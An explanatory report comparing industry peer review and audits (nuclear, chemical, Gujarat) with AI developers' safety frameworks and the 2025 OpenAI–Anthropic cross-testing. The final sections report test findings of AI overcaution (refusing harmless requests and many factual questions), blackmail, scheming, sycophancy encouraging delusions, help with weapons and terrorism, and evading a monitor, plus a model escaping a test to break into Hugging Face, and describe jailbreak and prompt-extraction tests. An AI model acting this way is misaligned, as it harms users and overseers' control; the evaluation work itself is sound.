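### What Fukushima exposed

The tsunami that hit Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011 was about 14 metres high, but the plant's defences were designed for a wave of less than 6 metres. The water cut the power to the cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. In 2008, engineers at the plant's owner, TEPCO, had calculated that a wave there could exceed 15 metres, but managers asked for further study instead of building higher defences.

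WANO's reviews at the time focused on how staff ran and maintained a plant. They largely left out its design and its preparations for a severe accident, so a well-run plant could do well in a review and still be unprotected against a flood. Japan also lacked a strong regulator to make up for this. A parliamentary inquiry later concluded that the industry had captured the agency supposed to supervise it.

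In October 2011 WANO's members agreed to hold reviews at least every four years and to cover emergency preparedness, severe accidents, stored fuel and some aspects of design. They also agreed to review companies' headquarters, where managers make decisions like TEPCO's. Japanese operators set up their own institute in 2012, modelled on INPO. These changes address gaps, but severe accidents are too rare to show whether the changes have worked. Reviewers who only check an AI developer's compliance with its own framework could repeat WANO's earlier mistake, because the framework may omit the most important danger.

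### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry began regulating itself for a similar reason. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most did not distinguish between chemical companies. Nash points out that trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries that the public and government distrust or consider unsafe.

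In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care and made it compulsory for members. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could satisfy by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so by the time King and Lenox wrote.

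Critics expected companies to exploit the programme. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, identified collective action problems, in which a company could share in the industry's better reputation without doing its part. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discussed two further dangers. Poor performers may be especially keen to join a scheme that makes them look respectable (adverse selection), and members may make less effort after joining (moral hazard). Supporters replied that meetings between companies would spread good techniques and shame the laggards.

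King and Lenox used the emissions reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered about 3,600 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Responsible Care included 130 of these companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit. They scored each company by how far its plants' emissions were above or below that level, and compared members with non-members.

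Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year on King and Lenox's scale, a small difference equal to about a ninth of the typical variation in companies' yearly improvement. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, although that test depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that membership slowed improvement, and more confident that it had not sped it up.

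A comparison of the years before and after the programme began found that non-members cut their emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster after 1990 than before, and members only about 2 points faster. The difference was smaller in a comparison of individual plants, because members' plants also sped up their cuts, though by less than non-members' plants.

This doesn't quite prove that the programme failed. King and Lenox suggested that it may have helped non-members more, by drawing attention to companies that had stayed out. If so, comparing members with those companies would understate its effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than others, and the data did not cover accidents, which Responsible Care was also supposed to prevent. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half. Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly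 to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

The association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, answered in the same article that it had already replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. It later required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. A federal report credited King and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve the programme, according to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*. The trade journalist Nick Basta called it "remarkable" that the programme had developed into one with compulsory compliance and audits.

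Not all the changes increased outside scrutiny. A former member of the association's Public Advisory Panel wrote in The Online Gadfly's *Environmental Ethics* that the association abolished the panel in 2000 and a short-lived successor in 2006. King and Lenox's data end in 1996, so they can't show whether certification reduced pollution. Certification is also limited as a check because it covers a company's procedures, which may be in order while its emissions remain high, and because the company chooses and pays the auditor.

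### The auditor trial in Gujarat

The trial in Gujarat dealt with this conflict of interest. Since 1996 heavily polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. An auditor visits three times a year and measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases. The regulator could disqualify dishonest auditors, and no auditor could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants picked and paid their own auditors. Plants in the trial that kept this arrangement paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while doing the work properly at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

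Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this system for about half of 473 plants, which they chose at random. The other plants continued as before. For two years, 2009 and 2010, the chosen plants had different rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
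- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

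Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for fine particles in chimney gas, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors had reported almost three quarters of their readings as just below the limit, where a false figure would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, they had falsely reported 29% of readings as legal.

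The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement was not due to more honest auditors taking over. Auditors under the new rules still placed too many readings just below the limit.

Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution, which was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction came from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explained this by the way the regulator punished violations, which meant that an honest audit gave only the worst polluters a reason to cut pollution. The regulator cut off the power or threatened closure in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold,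 but in fewer than 10% where the excess was under one and a half times the limit.

Because the plants were chosen at random, this study provides much stronger evidence of cause than the nuclear and chemical studies. But the researchers introduced the changes as a package and could not measure the effect of each one separately. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules also enlarged the estimated reduction in pollution, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when their readings are capped. Two years may also have been too short for auditors and the engineers checking them to start colluding.

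### How much a lenient pass is worth

The trial also shows that a reader learns little from a lenient auditor's pass. Under the old rules, about 56% of readings were within the limits, but auditors reported almost 85% as legal. If auditors never failed a legal reading, a pass raised the chance that a reading was legal only from 56% to about 66%. Under the new rules, 62% of readings were legal and auditors passed 67%, so on the same assumption a pass raised that chance from 62% to about 92%. In the earlier example of two rival developers, a similar difference in strictness decided whether a pass gave either of them a reason to hold back.

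Leniency also occurs beyond small auditors in India. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. After the American accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress set up a board to supervise the auditors of public companies but did not require companies to change auditors regularly, even though three former heads of the securities regulator had supported the idea. Companies still hired and paid their own auditors.

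INPO has permanent staff on its teams, which reduces the temptation for operators to go easy on each other. But nobody has tested its grades by sending a second team to repeat a random selection of evaluations, as the engineers did to test the Gujarat auditors.

### When review improves conduct and when it gives cover

| | Nuclear peer review | Responsible Care before certification | Gujarat audits under the new rules |
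|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged the company | INPO staff and other operators' employees | The company itself | An auditor assigned at random |
| Who could impose a cost | The NRC, the insurer and fellow executives | The association, which expelled nobody | The state regulator |
| Comparison | The same industry over time | Members and non-members | Two groups of plants formed at random |
| Result | Large gains in reliability | No faster cuts in pollution | Far fewer false reports and less pollution |
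| Main weakness | No plants without peer review | Members differed from non-members | Four changes tested together for two years |

None of these studies isolates the effect of having peers as reviewers. The clearest results come from Gujarat, where the auditors were not peers, while INPO, the best example of peer review, has the weakest causal evidence. Rivals who run the same kind of equipment may well notice more than an ordinary auditor, but their findings change little unless somebody acts on them. Philadelphia Electric resisted INPO until the NRC closed its plant, and in Gujarat only the plants most likely to face severe penalties cut their pollution. King's later article for the Tuck School also concluded that successful programmes rely on impartial checks of compliance and on outside pressure, from activist groups or the threat of regulation.

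A review can hide poor conduct when outsiders see only that a company takes part. King and Lenox called this a "smoke screen". If good and bad companies belong to the same program, the public can't tell them apart, and a company that has an accident can point to its membership as proof of care. A trade association may also find it easier to improve an industry's image than its conduct. The American oil industry had this problem before the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, when its main association both wrote safety standards and lobbied against regulation. Industry representatives told the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling that the standards had sunk to a "lowest common denominator" that almost every company could meet. INPO, by contrast, cannot legally advocate for nuclear power, according to Ellis.

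AI developers considering a joint review body resemble nuclear operators in that there are few of them and the public would blame them all for a disaster. But they compete much harder for customers, and no regulator with the NRC's powers backs their frameworks. The commission's co-chairman, William Reilly, called INPO a great success but said it complements government regulation and is "not a substitute" for it.

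The random re-checks used in Gujarat might be easier to apply to AI than to factories. A plant's emissions vary from day to day, so two honest readings can differ, but a developer can save a model and let a second team test the same version. The second team should not know the first team's result, and neither the developer nor the first team should choose the second team.

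## How far AI developers' safety frameworks can be compared

An outside team can repeat a developer's test only if it knows which results count as dangerous. Each AI developer defines those results in its own safety framework, so a joint review would have to begin by comparing the frameworks.

### The current texts

OpenAI has the oldest framework text of the five leading American developers. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in version 2, dated 15 April 2025, but most of the text goes back to December 2023, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026. In September, it added in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework for "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a training run is safe enough to continue.

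Anthropic rewrote its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February, and the current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is in version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. Meta announced the second version of its framework, renamed the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, on 8 April in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). xAI's current framework (2026) took effect on 30 June.

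Anthropic's rewritten policy is harder to compare with other frameworks because it now has two sets of safeguards for each threshold. Anthropic expects to carry out the first set, its own plan, whatever its rivals do. The second is a stricter set of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. A reviewer who compared OpenAI's requirements with these recommendations would overstate what Anthropic has promised.

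### The biological threshold side by side

The frameworks are most similar on biological weapons. The table below gives each framework's biological threshold, or the lower one if it has more than one. Google DeepMind's threshold is paraphrased from version 3.0 of its framework (September 2025).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Meaningful help for anyone with a basic technical background to create a known biological or chemical threat | Significant help for people with a basic technical background to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | A substantial contribution to a scenario that could end in catastrophe |
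| Test | Automated tests, then in-depth review | No test fixed in advance; a written argument about risk | "Early warning" tests with an alert level | An assessment of how far the model advances the scenario |
| Safeguard | Protection against misuse and theft before release | Filters, vetting of exempt users, attack testing and security for the weights | Limits on misuse, and security against insiders and well-resourced groups | Measures that mitigate the risk |
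| Who decides | Management, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Management; a separate trust approves outside reviewers | Google's internal governance bodies | Meta's senior leaders |
| If safeguards are missing | No release | No unconditional promise to stop | Release suspended until the company has addressed the risk | A list of measures, which in the 2025 version included stopping development |

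The trust in Anthropic's column is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and elect part of its board. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). At all four companies, though, the people who decide whether a model has crossed the threshold work for the developer that wants to sell it.

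A review body would have the most trouble comparing the row on tests. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It instead asks developers for a strong argument, and concedes that "one actor's view of what constitutes good risk assessment" may differ greatly from another's. If OpenAI also moves to safety cases, reviewers will have fewer fixed levels to compare and more arguments to judge.

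### Where thresholds match and where they only appear to

OpenAI's and Anthropic's lower biological thresholds nearly match. Both concern significant help to people with basic training in making known kinds of weapon, so a model that clearly crossed one would probably cross the other. This may be partly because the companies have discussed the subject for years. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes an emerging consensus on a core biological threshold, based on discussions among member companies and biosafety experts. The members were describing their own agreement, but the texts of the OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks support that description for the lower threshold.

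The frameworks agree less at the next level up, where both companies are concerned with new weapons. OpenAI's "Critical" level covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or one that can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human help. Anthropic's threshold is based on a well-funded team that lacks one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds. A model crosses it if it can replace that specialist from design through deployment.

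A model that greatly helps a leading specialist but could not replace one might therefore cross OpenAI's threshold and not Anthropic's. The developers' planned responses also differ. OpenAI promises to halt development at this level until it has defined adequate safeguards, while Anthropic plans to cover a wider range of uses with protections at least as strong as those for known weapons.

The companies also measure harm on different scales. OpenAI's "severe harm" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic sets its threshold for new biological weapons with events comparable to COVID-19 or worse in mind. A reviewer who treated OpenAI's "severe" and Anthropic's "catastrophic" as synonyms would miss a difference of several orders of magnitude in deaths.

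A third apparent match is the threshold both companies set for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, but they mean different speeds. Anthropic's threshold is double the normal rate of progress. In its example, a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9, so a year at double speed multiplies it by 81 (9²). One of OpenAI's tests for "Critical" is a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. By the figures in Anthropic's example, a full year at that pace would multiply effective scale by about 59,000 (9⁵). A company progressing at three times the normal speed would cross Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of this OpenAI test.

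Anthropic can also declare its threshold crossed based on what it expects. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold because of its rate of progress and the models it expected to build. A day earlier, it had published a technical report on its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not consider to have met the threshold. The two statements are consistent because the first concerns the company's research as a whole and the second concerns a single model. But a rival that uses OpenAI's test of sustained progress could not restate Anthropic's announcement in terms of that test without asking what Anthropic had observed.

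After Anthropic's February rewrite, some readers pointed out that "double" could mean either twice as much progress or researchers who were twice as productive. Anthropic settled on the first meaning in April, explaining that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the results. Two developers who had agreed on "doubling" in March could therefore have meant different thresholds.

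### Where no translation exists

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the company's Astra model at the Critical level for cyberattacks, which OpenAI had not done for any earlier model. OpenAI says that, with suitable tools and access, Astra can find new software flaws and develop attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets largely by itself. Anthropic's table of thresholds covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but not cyberattacks. Anthropic may still respond to a model like Astra, because its policy lets it pause whenever it sees fit, but a rival cannot tell from the policy when it would do so.

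xAI has used a kind of threshold that does not measure ability at all. In its framework of August 2025, it made release depend on the model answering fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, including questions about biological and chemical weapons. A brilliant model that refuses almost every such question passes this test, while a mediocre one that answers them all fails. OpenAI would place the first model at a high level before considering its refusals. No conversion table could turn one measure into the other, although a review team could run both tests on the same model.

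Safety frameworks are easier to compare when they refer to the same outside scale. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security for model weights, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. Google DeepMind's April update raised its standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which builds on RAND's second level, according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry meet roughly RAND's fourth level once models can help a strong team develop new biological weapons. A reviewer can see that these are different levels on the same scale, but still has to check whether they apply to the same danger and whether each is a commitment or, like Anthropic's, a recommendation.

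OpenAI has proposed another common scale. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want shared limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, because the company calculated them on its own internal code.

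### Competitor clauses

OpenAI's competitor clause allows it to lower its safeguards in a capability area if another company develops or releases a model at the High or Critical level in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to show that they are.

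In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it set no minimum and did not promise to announce a change.

Meta's first framework had a similar effect because of how it defined its threshold. A model met the threshold only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario, meaning one that nobody could bring about with existing tools. If a rival had already released an equally dangerous model, Meta's could fall below the threshold without changing. The 2026 version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, applies the threshold to models that would "substantially contribute" to the scenario. This wording makes a rival's release much less likely to affect the result, as long as Meta does not count rivals' dangerous models among the tools people already have.

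Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic now argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it no longer promises to pause when it has no significant lead over its competitors. It has instead made what it calls competitor-contingent commitments, under which it aims to meet its stricter recommendations if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. OpenAI's clause, by contrast, lets it weaken its safeguards in response to a careless rival.

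The effect of these clauses depends on which other developers have one. Suppose developers A and B both adopt OpenAI's clause, and safeguards can be scored from 0 to 10. Both start at 8. If A breaks its own rules and releases a model at 5, B may go down to 6 but no further, since it must remain stricter than A. A cannot use the clause to justify its 5, because it would have to be stricter than B. The decline stops there if both companies score safeguards in the same way.

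Suppose that neither company has broken any rule, but each scores its rival two points lower than the rival scores itself, perhaps because it cannot see the other's internal monitoring. A scores B at 6 and lowers its own safeguards to 7. B scores those safeguards at 5 and lowers its own to 6. A scores B's at 4 and lowers its own to 5. Each believes throughout that it is the stricter. OpenAI's demand for rigorous confirmation and its test of overall risk should prevent much of this, although a series of small reductions is easier to defend than one large one. A reviewer that scored both companies on the same scale would remove the error that started the decline.

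If two developers both have Anthropic's clause, each carries out its own plan and waits for evidence that the other is meeting the stricter standard. Neither lowers its safeguards, but the stricter standard may never take effect, even though both would accept it and both are following their policies. The word "relevant" could also allow one developer to keep all the others waiting by refusing to take part.

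If one developer has Anthropic's clause and another has OpenAI's, the result can depend on which acts first. For example, suppose developer A has Anthropic's clause, plans safeguards at level 6 and recommends a standard of 8, while developer B has OpenAI's clause and starts at 8. If A verifies B's safeguards first, A moves up to 8 and B has no reason to change. If B first notices that A is at 6, B may drop to 7, and A then has no reason to move up.

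Developers currently lack the information they need to apply these competitor clauses. InfoCom reported that OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, but said the decision was unrelated to any safety incidents. A company trying to apply a competitor clause would have to decide whether such a delay counted as a safeguard.

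### What published comparisons have found

METR uses the simplest method. It reads each policy and records whether it contains a given element, with quotations as evidence. An early edition covered three companies, all of which intended to explore outside accountability. The edition covering twelve companies is more useful for a joint review because it shows which promises are widespread. But it counts weak and strong promises alike, and it covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's. Its count of companies with conditions for halting development therefore predates Anthropic's change of position.

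The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade whole companies. In the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the highest overall grade and led five of the six domains. OpenAI led the sixth, risk assessment, because it ran a wider range of tests and worked with outside testers. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Mistral, the leading European developer, came last. It received a failing grade, as did xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

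The Future of Life Institute pointed out in *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) that OpenAI had not explained how it arrived at its thresholds, and that Google DeepMind had attributed its own to "ongoing analysis" without giving details. Without this information, a reviewer can compare the two developers' thresholds but cannot judge whether either developer's are appropriate.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, concentrates on risk management. In December 2025 its researchers scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from older safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The researchers calculated that a company could reach 52% by adopting the best practices already present across the twelve frameworks. This is perhaps the best available argument for comparing frameworks, since it suggests that developers have a lot to learn from one another's texts, although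 copying one another would still leave them only about halfway to the researchers' standard.

Raters agree more about the top of the ranking than about the middle. In July 2025, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both placed Anthropic first and OpenAI second. But SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, at 22% and 20%, while the institute gave Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D. SaferAI mainly scored how companies manage risk, whereas the institute also graded them on matters such as current harms and information sharing. A developer with a detailed framework and a poor wider record will do better under SaferAI's method.

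Readers of a framework can also disagree about what a change to it means. In its 2026 index, the institute credits Anthropic with a relatively established safety framework. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, lists the February rewrite among its failings because it gave up unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Both views are defensible, since the new policy requires more reporting than the old one but promises less restraint. A single score would hide that difference, so a review body would do better to present its findings on reporting and restraint separately.

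### Whether developers follow their frameworks

These comparisons cannot establish from the texts alone whether a company does what it has promised. OpenAI's framework was in force when one of the company's unreleased models escaped from a test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do, as Pachocki explained in Constantin's report. Someone reading the framework beforehand could not have known that it rested on this mistaken estimate. OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory when its most capable models are trained by reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards. The monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds about 20% to the computing power required.

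Companies sometimes disclose their own lapses. In October 2024, after a year under its first policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and in the same update it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. A reviewer who compared only the two policies would see the longer interval but not the missed deadline.

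A small edit to a policy can also bring a company into compliance with it. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote so that its security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders in general. Previously it had excluded only those working for a state. The standard kept its name, ASL-3, so a comparison by label would have shown no change. Anthropic does publish marked-up copies of most updates, which makes such edits easy to find.

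Evidence of how developers behave has to come from documents other than their frameworks and from people with access. Anthropic now publishes risk reports on its models, and METR questioned the methods of one but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi. In Frontier Risk's view, Google DeepMind's updated framework still relies on internal judgment with limited outside accountability. A table of thresholds therefore leaves out some of the difference between the two companies, namely what each allows outsiders to check.

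### How law pushes frameworks towards a common form

Three sets of rules now affect what the frameworks say, including laws in California and New York. California's Senate Bill 53 has been in effect since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places the heaviest duties on developers that earn over $500 million a year, according to TensorFeed's summary. These developers must publish a framework, and if they materially change it, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but requires companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days.

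The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI affects how frameworks are structured. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. In 2025 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The code names four risks that a framework must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It also requires developers to identify and analyse a risk before deciding whether it is acceptable. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) turns these requirements into a template for an imaginary developer, which shows how similar frameworks that follow the code could be.

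In May 2026, OpenAI followed this pattern in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It has tiers for the same four risks and sections on identifying, analysing and accepting them, in the code's order. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, but has no category for manipulation. When OpenAI (2026) announced the new document, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

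Anthropic similarly uses two documents. Its policy uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the term's plain meaning, such as a threat to human existence, and leaves California's definition to a separate compliance framework. Calvin complains that the compliance framework is weaker and contains no binding rules on how Anthropic uses its models internally.

The legal documents are easier to compare because regulators chose the headings. However, each company still sets its own thresholds under them, and the laws were modelled on the companies' voluntary policies, as GovAI notes. Competitor clauses and promises to halt are mostly in the voluntary texts, which a company can write as it likes. California prohibits a company from making materially false statements about whether it follows its published framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. That gives the state a reason to look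 into conduct that a comparison of texts would miss, though the fine is small for a company earning billions a year.

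## What happened when AI developers tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's released models. They published separate reports on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested, so the results now matter mainly as a record of how two rivals reviewed each other.

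### How the exercise worked

Anthropic tested the general-purpose OpenAI models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which can run with or without this kind of reasoning. Each company also ran the tests on its own models for comparison.

The testers used the public API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests to a model. Each company relaxed some of the safety filters that operate outside the model and would have blocked test questions. The results therefore apply to the models themselves, not to products such as ChatGPT, which add their own instructions and filters. According to NIST, American and British government institutes had already gone further by testing OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024.

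Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, looked at what the models were inclined to do in difficult simulated situations. They mainly used an automated auditor, built on a version of Claude Opus 4, that simulated users and fictional settings in thousands of long conversations. Claude Opus 4 also scored the transcripts, usually with no indication of which model had produced them. OpenAI's tests covered obeying higher-ranking instructions, resisting attempts to get around safety training, inventing facts, and scheming.

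### What Anthropic found in OpenAI's models

Bowman and colleagues found some of the clearest differences on misuse. When the system prompt (a business's standing instructions to a model) encouraged cooperation, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with improvised bombs, spyware and plans for terrorist attacks, usually after only a direct request. Claude Opus 4 did some of the same things but tended to do so only when given a more elaborate excuse, while o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were more cautious. GPT-4.1 also proposed moving a 68-year-old widow's savings into risky investments that would roughly triple the adviser's fees.

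In these extreme scenarios, caution occasionally led the models to refuse harmless requests. o3 did so in about 4% of conversations and Claude Sonnet 4 in less than 1%. In one case, o3 was acting as a company's security assistant and refused to review a routine document.

All the models except o3 struggled to some degree with sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, and even o3 had lapses. It gave a simulated cancer patient detailed advice on collecting evidence that an oncologist was poisoning them, and never questioned the increasingly implausible story. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were especially likely to encourage apparent delusions. They typically first suggested that the user seek help, but began encouraging the user's beliefs after a few more messages.

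Anthropic also used hand-built scenarios that tempt a model to do harm. In these, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. The researchers had to modify the scenarios for these two models, so they did not compare the results with those of other models. In another test, each model tried to complete a harmful side task without a monitoring model noticing. Anthropic's models succeeded considerably more often than OpenAI's, but probably mostly because Anthropic's software discarded the OpenAI models' reasoning between steps.

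Overall, the researchers judged that o3 and o4-mini behaved as their developers intended at least as reliably as Anthropic's own models. But o3's advantage depended on the method. It did no better than the Claude models when a second automated auditor ran 50 shorter investigations of each model, looking mostly for harmful answers.

### What OpenAI found in Anthropic's models

The Claude models did well at following instructions in order of rank. In one test, OpenAI gave each model a password to protect, then tried to trick the model into revealing it. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores. The Claude models also came first, slightly ahead of o3, when users tried to talk them out of following their system prompt. However, OpenAI's testers had found these attacks by working against OpenAI's own models, which may have made the test easier for Claude.

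A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to produce something it would normally refuse. OpenAI tested the models with 60 forbidden questions in roughly 20 variations each, about 1,200 prompts in total. The automatic grader scored the Claude models slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the apparent failures and concluded that grading errors explained most of the difference. In one example, a landlord asked how to disguise discrimination against disabled tenants. Claude Opus 4 answered with a list of lawful selection criteria, and the grader marked this as a failure because it was not a blunt refusal.

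The Claude models were vulnerable to harmful requests framed as questions about the past. Both explained which tactics had historically been most effective at promoting racism, while o3 and o4-mini refused to answer.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* concluded from the exercise that reasoning models generally resist jailbreaks. But in one of OpenAI's tests, where models had to tutor students in maths without giving away the answer, Claude Sonnet 4 without reasoning did much better than Claude Opus 4 with it. The most successful attack, which fooled all but one model, was a calm message from someone claiming to be a fellow tutor evaluating the lesson.

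OpenAI also asked factual questions without letting the models search the web. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of them. On one set of short questions, the Claude models and o3 had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers, but o3 nearly always attempted an answer.

Suppose two models are each right half the time when they answer. Out of 100 questions, a model that refuses 70 gives 15 right answers and 15 wrong ones, while a model that answers all of them gives 50 of each. A rival could truthfully report that the second model gives more than three times as many right answers, or more than three times as many wrong ones. OpenAI reported both sides of this trade-off, crediting the Claude models with recognising their own uncertainty but also saying that the refusals made them less useful.

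The last group of evaluations tested for scheming in 13 simulated tasks, which OpenAI had designed with the evaluation company Apollo Research. In one task, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and was then placed in a situation where using it would produce a much better result. OpenAI ran each task 100 times. The best performers were o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, while o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 with reasoning did worse, so there was almost no difference between the two companies' models. Some models wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test, which makes their behaviour harder to interpret.

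### Unequal conditions

Both companies warned against using the results as a precise ranking. Anthropic's main auditing software had been built for Claude, and OpenAI's models had to write commands in an unfamiliar text format. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with these commands in about 6% of conversations, often by saying they would use a tool and then not using it. Anthropic left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model at the time, because it did not work with the API that Anthropic's tools supported best.

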